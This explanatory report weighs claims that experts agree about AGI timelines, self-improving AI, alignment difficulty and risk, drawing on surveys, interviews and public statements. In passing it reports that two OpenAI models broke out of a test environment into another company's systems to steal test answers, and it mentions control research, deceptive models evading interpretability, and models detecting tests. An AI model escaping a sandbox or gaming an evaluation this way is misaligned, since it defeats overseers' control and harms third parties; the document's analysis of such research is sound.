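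Even if the 76% figure were accurate, it wouldn't mean that experts think AGI is far away, because a researcher may expect someone to find the missing idea next year. The two claims at the start of this section are therefore compatible, although people usually present them as opposites.

Since that survey, AI has done things that many researchers then considered remote. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* that in September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which about 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours. This doesn't refute the 76%, because proving theorems isn't the same as doing everything people can do, and it doesn't show that scale alone was responsible. But a respondent who doubted current approaches because they seemed poor at long chains of reasoning would have good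 reason to reconsider. Nobody has surveyed the same people since.

### Whether AI will improve itself

Some experts expect human-level AI soon because they think AI will speed up its own development. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the next round of research. If each round came faster than the last, the result would be what the mathematician I. J. Good called an "intelligence explosion".

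In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, respondents read an argument that once AI does nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent gave the argument about an even chance of being broadly correct. The median estimates for a dramatic acceleration in technological progress were 20% within two years of human-level AI and 80% within thirty years.

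A stronger claim, that experts see automated AI research as one of the greatest dangers, comes from interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, report that 20 of the 25 named it among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The most common reason, raised in 18 interviews, was that it would make every other AI risk arrive faster. In 17, researchers worried that regulators and the public wouldn't be able to keep up.

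Most of these researchers also doubted that progress would explode. In 16 of the 25 interviews, they raised technical obstacles such as limited computing power. Since 20 of the 25 called automated AI research a top risk, at least 11 of those 20 must also have expressed doubts about explosive growth. The researchers disagreed about timing and about what to do. Some wanted "red lines", limits that would trigger a strong response from governments or developers if a company crossed them. Others thought nobody could define or enforce such limits, and several preferred to make companies report what they were doing.

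Researchers at the leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automating their own work, while academics more often saw major obstacles. One PhD student doubted that language models could come up with ideas that change a field. Some academics disagreed, including a professor who saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student. Interviewees attributed the gap partly to culture. Academics said that their colleagues reward criticism and may treat talk of an intelligence explosion as cranky. Company staff said they had watched earlier predictions of failure turn out wrong, but also that believers tend to leave universities for the companies. Sceptics added that companies have an incentive to impress investors.

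LEAP's first three surveys, in 2025, found little sign of a divide between groups of experts. Among 408 comparisons between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy experts, only 7.8% showed a statistically significant difference, when chance alone would produce about 5%. But only 20 of the 76 industry experts on the panel worked at five leading AI companies, so the surveys could easily have missed a difference between those companies and universities.

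The 25 interviews don't show what most AI researchers think. Field and colleagues invited 182 people. They found 15 of their participants through papers and workshops on subjects such as self-improving AI, and the other 10 through personal contacts and recommendations. They used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to sort interviewees' positions for some of their charts, and some of the counts are hard to reconcile. According to the abstract, 17 of 25 expected companies to increasingly keep such systems for internal use, but according to the results section, half of the 20 who clearly addressed the question did. Field and colleagues state that they make no claim about a consensus among AI researchers. One of their interviewees, a PhD student, didn't think most researchers even considered the problem.

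### How academic opinion has moved

In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (November 2026), the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer, who had served on the AAAI panel, described how much the mood had changed. He recalled a 2017 meeting at Asilomar, California, attended by academics, people from the technology industry and futurists. Only the futurists talked freely about an intelligence explosion. Academics avoided such speculation because their field had lost funding and respect after earlier researchers promised too much.

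By 2026 he found people much harder to sort. Academics were still somewhat more cautious, but he thought it had become very hard to find a concrete task that AI researchers would confidently say AI won't be able to do for a long time. Some told him that AI would surely surpass people at every cognitive task soon enough, though they seemed to be living as before.

Conitzer describes his own impressions, formed partly at events run by people worried about AI, and gives no numbers. His account is still useful because he was one of the cautious academics himself. It also suggests that experts may agree less about self-improvement than they seem to. At an October 2026 event held by the safety organisation FAR.AI, his working group tried to list the conditions under which starting recursive self-improvement would make sense. The suggestions ranged from fixing computer security to making sure that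 AI wouldn't take over most of the universe with space probes. The group soon realised that its members meant different things by "recursive self-improvement". It has already begun if the term only requires that some steps in building new models rely on AI, but not if it requires that people have no part in the process.

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. The company attributed one new model's unusually strong results to more computing power and organisational investment. Then, in an interview published on 29 November, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, as The News International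 reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*.

The two statements could both be true. If new advances are getting harder to find, AI's help might be keeping progress steady, so that AI contributes a lot without any visible acceleration. Things may also have changed in the weeks between the two statements, or Kavukcuoglu may have been using the term more loosely. Someone who quotes only one statement can make the company appear to support either side.

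### Why old surveys can't settle it

AI Impacts' 2023 respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could produce publishable theorems or solve a long-standing problem in mathematics. AI solved a Millennium Prize Problem less than three years later. In 2025 the median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance that AI would substantially help solve one of those problems by 2040, and a quarter of the experts gave 30% or less. These forecasts may have been reasonable, since unlikely things happen, but the people who made them have learned a great deal since.

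Most researchers have probably moved their dates closer, but we can't work out by how much, and some may have moved them further away. Between 2016 and 2022, a period of rapid progress in AI, the AI Impacts date for automating every occupation moved 28 years further away. A researcher who sees AI prove famous theorems but struggle with housework might conclude that mathematics was easier for machines than expected, and keep the same date for everything else.

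The 2047 estimate is more than three years old, and it had shifted by 13 years since the previous survey, little over a year earlier. The AAAI answers are at least a year and a half old. Finding out whether published AI researchers now agree that human-level AI is near would require asking a similar sample the same questions again and publishing the answers within months.

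## The claim that alignment researchers agree on the problem and its solutions

Alignment researchers are a far smaller group than published AI researchers, and they mostly follow the same forums and read one another's work. People outside the field often treat them as a bloc that believes alignment is very hard and nobody is close to solving it. People inside the field do this too, especially when they want to show that their own approach is needed. AE Studio, a software company with an alignment research team, says on its website that less than 10% of alignment researchers think "today's methods will solve the problem before AGI".

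### The AE Studio survey of 2024

The website gives no date or source for the figure, but an older version of AE Studio's page links it to a survey the company ran in spring 2024. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports that about 125 alignment researchers took part. Nearly all had seen a post on LessWrong, a forum where much of the field discusses its work. More than half were under 30, about 40% had been in the field for at least two years, and 18% led or helped lead an alignment organisation.

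Respondents rated statements on a five-point scale. They most often chose "somewhat disagree" for the statement that current alignment research was on track to solve alignment before AGI, and by AE Studio's count fewer than one in ten agreed. They also tended to disagree that current research covers the plausible approaches well.

The website replaces "current alignment research is on track" with "today's methods will solve the problem". This probably doesn't exaggerate the result, because anyone who thought today's methods were good enough would presumably also say that research was on track. The older page wrongly credited the answer to "top alignment researchers", a strange description of a mostly young group recruited through a forum post. The present tense is also misleading, since the answers date from spring 2024.

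Researchers who agree that the field is "not on track" may still disagree about how hard alignment is. Some may think it is nearly impossible, while others think it is quite manageable but too few people are working on it. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an older forum post, says that the field isn't on track but calls the problem solvable. On balance, AE Studio's respondents also did not reject the idea that the field would make significant progress before AGI.

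In the comments under the forum version, AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, one reader said he had given up on the questionnaire because it was long and poorly worded, and he suspected that busy senior people had done the same. AE Studio replied that about 80% of respondents had funding for their alignment work, and that they included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. But a company would be on that list even if only one of its staff had responded. Nobody knows how many alignment researchers saw the post and ignored it, so the survey's response rate can't be calculated.

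The company also had a stake in the result. It works on what it calls neglected approaches, and researchers' doubts about the field's current methods are a good argument for funding such work. Berg and colleagues were open about this interest and published the anonymised answers so that others could check them.

AE Studio also concluded from the same data that "alignment researchers generally support pausing or dramatically slowing AI development". More than 60% of the respondents agreed with that, which is a clear majority but may fall short of a 70% cut-off for consensus. However, in *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a set of interviews with safety experts, one of the most common criticisms of the safety movement was that it advocated an unhelpful pause.

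Another conclusion was that most alignment researchers didn't expect AGI within five years. That still seemed to be true in February 2026, when 78% of respondents to the Summit on Existential Security's survey put the date for a 50% chance of AGI after 2030, although they were a different group answering a differently worded question.

### Eight DeepMind researchers and Yudkowsky's list

In June 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published 43 reasons to expect that AGI will kill everyone. Two months later, eight members of DeepMind's alignment team rated their agreement with each one and added comments. The result, *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*, is the closest anyone has come to checking a set of supposedly shared beliefs one by one.

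The team listed nine arguments that drew the most agreement, four that drew the most disagreement and 16 that divided its members most. The other 14 fell in between.

| Yudkowsky's argument | The team's view | Comments from members |
|---|---|---|
| AI won't stop at human ability or human learning speed | Agreed | Possibly a major disagreement with other machine learning researchers |
| A capable enough unaligned AI could easily take over | Agreed | Much depends on how capable "enough" is |
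| Training an AI on a simple goal doesn't make it adopt that goal | Agreed | One member thought this more false than true as worded |
| An AI that pursues goals will tend to resist correction | Agreed | Developers may be able to avoid building AI that pursues goals so single-mindedly |
| Some problems will first appear when AI is already dangerous | Agreed | Researchers can create similar problems in safe settings |
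| The world can't just decide not to build AGI | Split | Very hard, but Western companies might cooperate and buy time |
| AI weak enough to be safe is too weak to help | Split | Limited AI could help people cooperate |
| Capabilities will jump and break many safeguards at once | Split | Fast gains needn't be sudden |
| Nobody can put a chosen goal into an AI or check that it is there | Split | Tools for reading a model's internals could change this |
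| No plan that people can check is powerful enough to save the world | Split | Checking a plan is easier than making one |
| Someone must use AI for a decisive act that stops all other dangerous AI | Rejected | Better to use AI to improve regulation or explain the risks |
| Nobody has a plan | Rejected | The world can survive without the kind of plan Yudkowsky wants |

The team mostly accepted Yudkowsky's account of what a misaligned superintelligence could do and why training might produce one. Many of the claims it split on or rejected were about what people could do in response. Someone could cite the first five rows as evidence that DeepMind's researchers agreed with the field's best-known pessimist, or the last two as evidence that they disagreed with him.

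Agreement with individual arguments is also weak evidence of agreement with the conclusion. Suppose a conclusion needs ten independent steps to be true, and a researcher thinks each one is 80% likely. The researcher "mostly agrees" with every step but should give the conclusion a probability of only 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Yudkowsky's arguments don't form a simple chain like this, since some support others and he doesn't need all of them. Even so, a researcher can "mostly agree" with many of them and still expect things to turn out well.

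The DeepMind researchers also noticed that people often agreed with an argument as stated but not with how much it added to the danger. Many of these cases ended up as "mostly agree" or "unclear", and the researchers concluded that they should have collected two scores for each argument. They sorted every row of their results from most to least agreement, so readers can't see whether the same person objected each time or different people objected to different arguments.

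The most useful part of the exercise may be the list of questions behind the disagreements, including whether capabilities will increase smoothly, whether developers will know how capable their models are, and whether AI will become useful for alignment research before it becomes good at deception. Eight people at one company can't represent the field, but their list shows how colleagues who share an employer and most premises can still disagree about the prospects.

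### Whether alignment has turned out easier than expected

Over the winter of 2025–26, some well-known researchers became much more optimistic. *No, alignment isn't solved*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his AI safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. He thinks current strategies will be enough. David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI will cause extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment.

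Garriga-Alonso gives two main reasons. Language models learn from huge amounts of human writing, so they pick up a good understanding of human values before anyone tries to align them. Progress has also been smooth and expensive, which makes it unlikely that one new model will suddenly be able to overpower everyone else. Developers can therefore fail many times and learn from each failure. Yudkowsky assumes in his list that they must succeed on their first attempt with a dangerous system.

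Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agrees that developers can improve their safeguards step by step. But he told Transformer that the field is still working "on easy mode", because models aren't really superhuman yet. Evan Hubinger, also at Anthropic, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, made much the same point. Greenblatt expects many methods to start failing once models are far more capable than people. Stuart Russell thinks safe AI is possible but doubts that companies will make it safe enough without regulation. Greenblatt also thinks the risk depends heavily on effort, and has written that strong international coordination and heavy investment in safety could reduce existential risk from misalignment to 7%.

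These researchers disagree more about future models than about today's. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for Anthropic's staff, calls most current language models "pretty well aligned" but still considers the problem hard and unsolved. *How hard a problem is alignment* describes becoming less worried because of how language models turned out, but guesses that the work is only 10–20% done and won't be finished in time at the current pace. The disagreement is about whether methods that work on systems people can check will keep working on systems they can't, and good behaviour from current models is only weak evidence about that.

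Garriga-Alonso's departure also illustrates a problem with surveying the field. If researchers who decide that alignment is nearly solved stop working on it, most respondents to surveys of current alignment researchers will keep saying it isn't, even if many of their former colleagues have changed their minds.

### Which research to do

AE Studio's respondents had fairly clear preferences in 2024. They were most excited about testing what models can and will do, and about interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. They were less excited about getting AI to do alignment research, and least excited about theory.

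Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) shows that the field's main research programmes start from very different assumptions. Teams that align models by repeatedly adjusting their behaviour tend to assume that progress will be smooth and that models won't be good at deception early on. Researchers who work on "control" assume that a model is already trying to get around its safeguards, and look for ways to get useful work out of it anyway. A researcher can do control work as insurance without believing the worst case is likely, so their choice of programme doesn't reveal what they expect to happen.

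Researchers don't even agree on what counts as alignment work. In *PSA* (June 2026), Nguyen and Barnett argued that almost nobody in AI safety is working on alignment, by which they meant aligning superintelligence. They classed much of the community's work, including evaluations, policy and control, as indirect, but thought some of the work on making current models behave well might also help with aligning superintelligence. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 people at AI companies do that kind of work on current models, in some sense. Whether "almost nobody" is accurate depends mainly on whether those people count as working on alignment.

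The same ambiguity affected two rounds of polls that Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), a group that wants AI systems to care about everything that can suffer, ran in June and July 2026. In the comments on the first round, *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and Woodward, 2026), one respondent pointed out that some people use "alignment" for an extremely demanding theoretical goal, while others just mean that an AI tries to act like a well-intentioned person. She considered the first good but very hard to achieve, and the second possibly dangerous.

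In the second round, CaML asked a panel of 14 researchers to rate 14 statements from −5 (strongly disagree) to +5 (strongly agree). It then asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum to rate those statements and one more on the same scale. Readers cast 1,444 votes, about 96 per statement.

| Statement | Forum readers | Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Extra work on AI "s-risks" (risks of suffering on a vast scale) matters more than extra work on existential risks | Average −1.2 | Average +1.2, the panel's most divided answer |
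| Work on s-risks is on track | Average −2.0; 3 of 73 agreed | Disagreed on average |
| AI safety neglects the suffering of non-humans | The readers' most divided answer | Members disagreed with one another |
| Deceptive AIs will be able to hide from interpretability tools | 84% agreed | Average +0.4, divided |
| Developers should promote compassion in AI | 89% agreed | Not asked |

The standard deviation, which measures how far answers typically lie from the average, was 3.2 for the statement that most divided the panel and 3.1 for the one that most divided the readers. It would have been about 3.2 if people had spread their answers evenly over all 11 points on the scale. So for these two statements, you can infer almost nothing about any one person's view from the average.

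AE Studio's respondents had ranked interpretability research near the top two years before this result. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, since someone who expects deceptive AIs to evade today's tools may want better ones for that reason. One panelist thought the tools would work with reasonable precautions, as long as developers didn't train models in ways that taught them to hide.

CaML's panel was unrepresentative of alignment researchers. A commenter counted about five members who mainly work on animal welfare or digital minds, and at least two more who focus on suffering. This criticism, which CaML accepted, especially undermines the panel's average of +1.2 on s-risks. The organisers also warned that the forum attracts a particular kind of reader, that they couldn't distinguish a neutral answer from an uncertain one, and that people understood terms such as "neglected" differently.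 Both sides could be right about whether AI safety neglects non-humans, because those who thought it does tended to compare the attention non-humans get with the moral stakes, while those who disagreed compared it with how little most people care.

### Where the Summit's attendees wanted more money

The Summit's 59 respondents also said whether the community working on existential risks should direct more or less of its resources to each kind of risk, from "much less" (−2) to "much more" (+2). On average, they favoured more work on AI-enabled human takeover (+0.78), in which people use AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent dictatorship. Of the 59, 43 (73%) wanted "more" or "much more" work on it. "Better futures" work, which aims to make the long-term future go well and not just to avoid disaster, averaged +0.51.

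Misaligned AI takeover, the danger that most people associate with this community, got an average of −0.14, a slight lean towards spending less. The organisers thought this might be their most surprising result. The lean came almost entirely from attendees who expected AGI after 2032, while those who expected it sooner leaned towards spending more. The group may also have been evenly balanced, because the margin of error for 59 people would be about a quarter of a point if answers typically lay about one point from the average.

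One critic wasn't surprised, because he thought the question was confusing. Some attendees may have asked for more spending on every risk, while others may have assumed a fixed budget, so that more for one risk meant less for another. Either way, the question was about changes to current spending, so someone who considers misaligned AI the greatest danger could still want the next dollar to go to a danger that hardly anyone is working on.

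Attendees could also choose up to three of 14 areas that most needed significantly more resources. Advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy and relations between China and the United States received the most votes. Technical safety research came tenth, chosen by 15% of the 58 people who answered. The organisers found wide agreement in the attendees' memos that the field lacked talented people more than money. But they recorded active debates about how well alignment is going, and about whether having AI do alignment research is a real plan or only a hope.

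The 73% figure would pass a 70% cut-off for consensus within this group, but the Summit wasn't a meeting of alignment researchers alone.

### How often researchers prefer the same proposal

If alignment researchers agreed on solutions, they should be able to agree on which research proposals are good. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this while building a benchmark for AI models. It estimates that human experts match the benchmark's labels 77% of the time, compared with 60% for the best model tested. The 77% figure could easily be misquoted as the rate at which safety researchers agree with each other about good research.

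The study used 135 proposals that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote in response to 45 questions, such as how to anticipate attacks that safety tests miss. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four assigned to each question. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues checked how often one researcher's preference between two proposals matched those of the researchers in the other pair for that question.

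| Which preferences | Agreement with other researchers |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 49% |
| Only where the researcher felt strongly confident, after discussion | 68% |
| The final benchmark of 92 pairs | 77% |

Chance alone would give 50%. Talking to a colleague didn't help overall, and the researchers agreed clearly more often than chance only when one of them felt strongly confident after the discussion. To build the benchmark, Baig and colleagues limited how often any one proposal could appear and kept only confident preferences in which the researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. The 77% therefore describes agreement about the clearest cases. Among the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

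These numbers probably make the field look more divided than it is. One model wrote all the proposals, so they may have been closer in quality than a typical set of human ones. A commenter on the *TASTE* forum post calculated that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal, including the discussion. Some of the disagreements came from misreading the text. But others were real differences over whether a technique would work, which matter to anyone deciding which projects to fund.

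### Documents written to record agreement

The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities came out of an April 2025 conference of more than 100 participants from 11 countries, including the United States and China. A committee of experts drafted the document and revised it in response to participants' comments. It divides safety research into three broad areas: building trustworthy systems, assessing their risks, and monitoring and intervening once they are in use. It argues for "defence in depth", which means using several layers of protection because any one may fail.

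This is an agreement about which questions deserve research. A scientist who expects interpretability to fail and one who expects it to solve most of the problem can both endorse a document that recommends studying it. The document mainly lays out technical problems and doesn't settle how hard alignment is or which method will succeed. It is evidence that scientists from rival countries want much of the same research, but not that they agree on a solution.

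The International AI Safety Report, whose second edition appeared in February 2026, summarises evidence and doesn't recommend particular policies. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, chairs it, and more than 100 experts contributed. An advisory panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations commented on drafts. The chair and writers control the content, whereas governments must approve each line of the summaries of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

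The report makes its firmest claims about what researchers have already observed. It finds, for example, that safeguards have improved but still fail, and that models have become better at telling tests apart from real use, which makes the tests less reliable. It records disagreement about future dangers. The first edition, from January 2025, said that some experts consider a loss of control over AI implausible, some consider it likely, and others see a modest chance that deserves attention because the harm would be so severe. The 2026 edition also treats the likelihood as disputed, so the report is not evidence that experts agree in expecting to lose control of AI.

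### What is shared and what is contested

Alignment researchers come closest to agreeing that nobody yet has a method that will reliably align systems far more capable than people. The researchers AE Studio surveyed, the DeepMind team and Anthropic's alignment leaders all lean toward this view, although Garriga-Alonso shows that informed people disagree. Most researchers also seem to accept that training can give a model goals its developers didn't intend, and that testing models and studying their internals are worthwhile.

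Alignment researchers disagree about whether ordinary trial and error will be enough, whether dangerous problems will show up in time to fix them, and where extra money should go. On individual projects, they may agree only slightly more often than chance. An accurate version of the claim would be that most alignment researchers think the problem is unsolved for superhuman AI, but that they don't agree on how hard it is or how to solve it.

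## The claim that the people building AI fear it and want it slowed

The people who build AI are the engineers, scientists and managers at companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and most of them don't do alignment research. A warning from them impresses the public more than one from an academic, because they know the newest systems and have a financial stake in them.

By late 2026 there was a lot of evidence for the claim. In July, more than 1,100 lab employees signed a statement asking for tools to pace AI development. In September, a departing Anthropic researcher wrote that the people building AI think it could kill everyone, and several colleagues publicly agreed. Within days, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were urging the industry to slow down (Huo, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down*). Axios' *Labs are begging for someone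 to slow the AI race* pointed out that these warnings came from the people with the strongest incentives to keep racing.

The claim combines two opinions that don't always go together. Someone can fear AI and still want their own company to go faster, so that a careful developer reaches the most powerful systems before a careless one. *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'* (Chivers, 2026) reports that the departing researcher, Jacob Coxon, accused Anthropic of reasoning this way, saying it was racing because it believed itself to be the only responsible lab. Other people want a slower pace because they worry about hacking or lost jobs, and give little thought to extinction.

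### What a signature shows

A signature shows public support for a text, but not the signer's reasons or how many people declined to sign. Organisers usually want many names, so they have a reason to choose wording that people with different opinions can accept. Readers can infer less about any one signer when the wording is broader.

A signature is also stronger evidence of what someone believes when the signer risks something by giving it. An engineer who criticises her employer in public risks her job, so she probably means it, but she risks very little by signing a letter that her chief executive has already signed.

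Some experts signed the Future of Life Institute's pause letter of March 2023 for reasons other than fear of extinction. The letter asked whether we should develop nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber and replace us, a passage that Brookings describes as its animating concern. Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, interviewed some of the early signatories for *Why They're Worried* (2023). Relatively few of them saw AI as a looming threat to humanity itself. Many were more concerned about how fast the companies were competing, and many signed without expecting the pause to happen. The interviews included only signers who agreed to talk, so they can't show what share of all the signers had each motive.

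The Center for AI Safety's May 2023 statement is better evidence of concern about extinction, because it named extinction and ranked it with pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of prominent people signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. But the statement gave no probability, so a signature doesn't show how large the signer thought the risk was.

Some of the people building AI rejected the fear that it would take over. *Dispute over threat of extinction posed by artificial intelligence* (AI Now Institute, 2023) reports that Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, called that fear "preposterously ridiculous". Sarah Myers West, the institute's managing director, thought the warnings contained more rhetoric than analysis.

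### Pacing the Frontier

According to *Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 statement by lab employees, the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research. The signers argue that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and that the world might need to buy time. But no company or country wants to slow down alone, they say, and nobody has the technical and governance tools to pace the whole field. They therefore ask the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

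The statement supports having a way to slow AI development, but it doesn't mention extinction or call for any company to slow down now.

Some coverage blurred the difference between asking for a way to pace AI and asking for a slowdown. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) used the statement's own verb in its title, but the headline above the article described the request as "a way to slow AI down". The article explained that the statement was not a call to stop. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) had a headline about an "AI slowdown plan", which suggests that the signers had already decided on a slowdown. The article quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them and said "they don't want a pause". *AI researchers urge international safeguards* (Hsiao, 2026) described a framework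 that could slow AI if risks outpaced human oversight. That is a reasonable guess at when the signers would use such tools, but the statement doesn't specify a trigger.

None of these headlines is badly wrong, but shortening them again can change their meaning, as when "staff want a way to slow AI if necessary" becomes "staff want AI slowed".

#### The signers' reasons

When the statement had 1,171 signatures, 76 signers (6.5%) had added personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wanted the world to coordinate "to slow down the race", which he called deadly. Christian Ryan of Anthropic, who is not American, saw US support for the effort as vital to the liberties of the free world. Laura Weidinger of Google wrote that if AI will be as transformational as electricity, people should introduce it deliberately. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted to help establish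 common knowledge that coordination might become necessary.

A later copy of *Pacing the Frontier* includes a comment from Ilya Sutskever, who agreed that the problem is real but warned that a bad implementation could make things worse. Jasjeet Sekhon, chief strategy officer at Google DeepMind, looked forward to the benefits of "the coming intelligence explosion" and wanted to pace only the riskiest capabilities. Gao and Sekhon would presumably disagree about how much to slow down, yet each counts as one signature. Signatories who wrote a comment probably also feel more strongly than the 93% who didn't.

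The timing may also have mattered, because OpenAI had recently disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to a test. David Krueger, an AI researcher who founded the nonprofit Evitable, told Nolan he guessed that many signers felt a general unease that had several causes.

Tyler Johnston, who runs an AI watchdog group called the Midas Project, said the statement revealed a "strong consensus" among bitter rivals. It is striking that senior people from competing companies signed the same statement. But the list includes only people who agreed with the text, so it would look equally unanimous if nine out of ten employees had refused to sign.

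#### What share of lab staff signed

The number of signatures rose from 1,134 on the first day to 1,386 in the later copy. We can't calculate what share of eligible people signed, because the statement doesn't give the number who could have. It is also unclear who should be counted. The signers include Schulman, the chief scientist of a small company called Inherent, and an employee of the OpenAI Foundation, as well as staff of the four big companies. Google and Meta also employ many people who have nothing to do with AI research.

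The 1,386 people who signed were not a majority of all staff, since Google DeepMind alone employs more than twice that many people. For illustration, they would be about 14% of 10,000 eligible staff, or about 7% of 20,000. The share could be much higher among senior researchers, since the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and several of Anthropic's founders signed.

If only a small share of eligible employees signed, that wouldn't mean the rest disagreed. With 10,000 eligible people and 1,386 signatures, true support could be anywhere from 14% to nearly 100%.

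Stan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both officially endorsed the statement. Employees who signed it were therefore publicly agreeing with their employer. Their signatures are weaker evidence of private conviction than signatures on a protest letter would be, though this doesn't mean anyone signed insincerely.

### A statement that opponents signed together

People can sign the same statement for opposite reasons. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic went public, the Center for AI Safety released a statement calling it "not a safe AI company" and accusing it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also pointed to Anthropic's February 2026 decision to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that the signers ranged from safety researchers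 to accelerationists, who want AI development to go faster.

A safety researcher would most likely sign because they think Anthropic is not cautious enough. An accelerationist might sign because the company's warnings look hypocritical, and discrediting Anthropic could weaken the case for regulating everyone else. If Anthropic responded by stopping its most advanced training runs, many of the safety researchers would be delighted, but many of the accelerationists would be appalled.

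The Center for AI Safety counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November, about as many as *Pacing the Frontier* had at its launch. Adding the two lists together as 2,000 experts who want AI slowed would be a mistake, because the November list includes people who want the opposite and wasn't limited to lab staff. Its best-known signers include the psychologist Steven Pinker, who has long been sceptical of the idea that AI will cause human extinction.

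### Coxon's claim about his colleagues

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. In posts that drew more than 150 million views, he wrote that those building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade ends. He added that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private, according to The Washington Times (2026).

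Gizmodo was amazed by the reaction to what it called "not-at-all breaking news". Fortune (2026) counted at least five notable resignations or mass statements over safety at the leading labs since 2023, including this one and *Pacing the Frontier*, but the number of current employees who immediately backed him was new. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected many of their replies. Chivers's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) added the safety researcher Paul Christiano, and The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* gave an estimate from Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind.

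| Person | Position | What they said about the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | Leads alignment science at Anthropic | Coxon is correct; over 10% chance of extinction within the next decade |
| Anna Wang | Technical staff at Anthropic, formerly at Google DeepMind | A common sentiment among her peers; no number |
| Jason Wolfe | Technical staff at OpenAI | Doesn't know his probability of literal extinction, but sees many ways for AI to go badly |
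| Drake Thomas | Technical staff at Anthropic | He and others are scared; would give up his shares for a 1% better chance of survival |
| Alex Turner | Left Google DeepMind in June 2026 | Many researchers think they are building something that could kill everyone; no number |
| Neel Nanda | Research scientist at Google DeepMind | At least a 10% chance of extinction, which he called "ridiculously high" |
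| Geoffrey Hinton | Nobel laureate | 10% is a reasonable estimate |
| Paul Christiano | Safety researcher | "Meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term |

#### "Could", and by when

Only Hubinger, Nanda and Hinton gave numbers, all around 10%, which is much lower than a reader might expect from the words "earnestly believe". Coxon wrote that his colleagues believe AI *could* kill everyone, not that they expect it to, and someone who puts the chance at 2% also believes it could.

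Coxon's deadline has less support than the rest of the claim. Hubinger wrote that Coxon was correct, but Hubinger's own estimate covers the ten years to September 2036. If a 10% risk were spread evenly over that period, only about 4 percentage points would fall before the end of 2030. Hubinger said "more than" 10% and may not spread the risk evenly, so his figure for 2030 could be higher or lower. Christiano did describe a danger in the very near term, but it was a loss of control, which people might survive.

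Such estimates depend heavily on the deadline, as the 2022 forecasting tournament showed. Someone can agree that AI could kill everyone without agreeing that it could do so by 2030.

#### Which people building AI

Coxon didn't say how many of his colleagues hold this belief. He was reporting what he had heard in three years of conversations, as were Wang and Turner. Their testimony is valuable because it comes from three companies and outsiders don't hear what lab staff say in private. But people talk most with colleagues who share their interests, so an employee who worries about extinction may meet far more worried colleagues than the average employee does.

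Several of the people who backed Coxon, including Hubinger and Turner, work or have worked on AI safety. Safety researchers tend to give higher estimates of the danger than other experts, so their replies don't show what the engineers who build data centres or products think. Coxon is a useful exception, because his job was to make models more capable.

The replies were also voluntary. An employee who thought the whole thing was silly had little to gain by arguing with a post that 150 million people had seen. But worried employees also had reasons to keep quiet, especially at Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public. These effects would bias the replies in opposite directions, and nobody has measured either.

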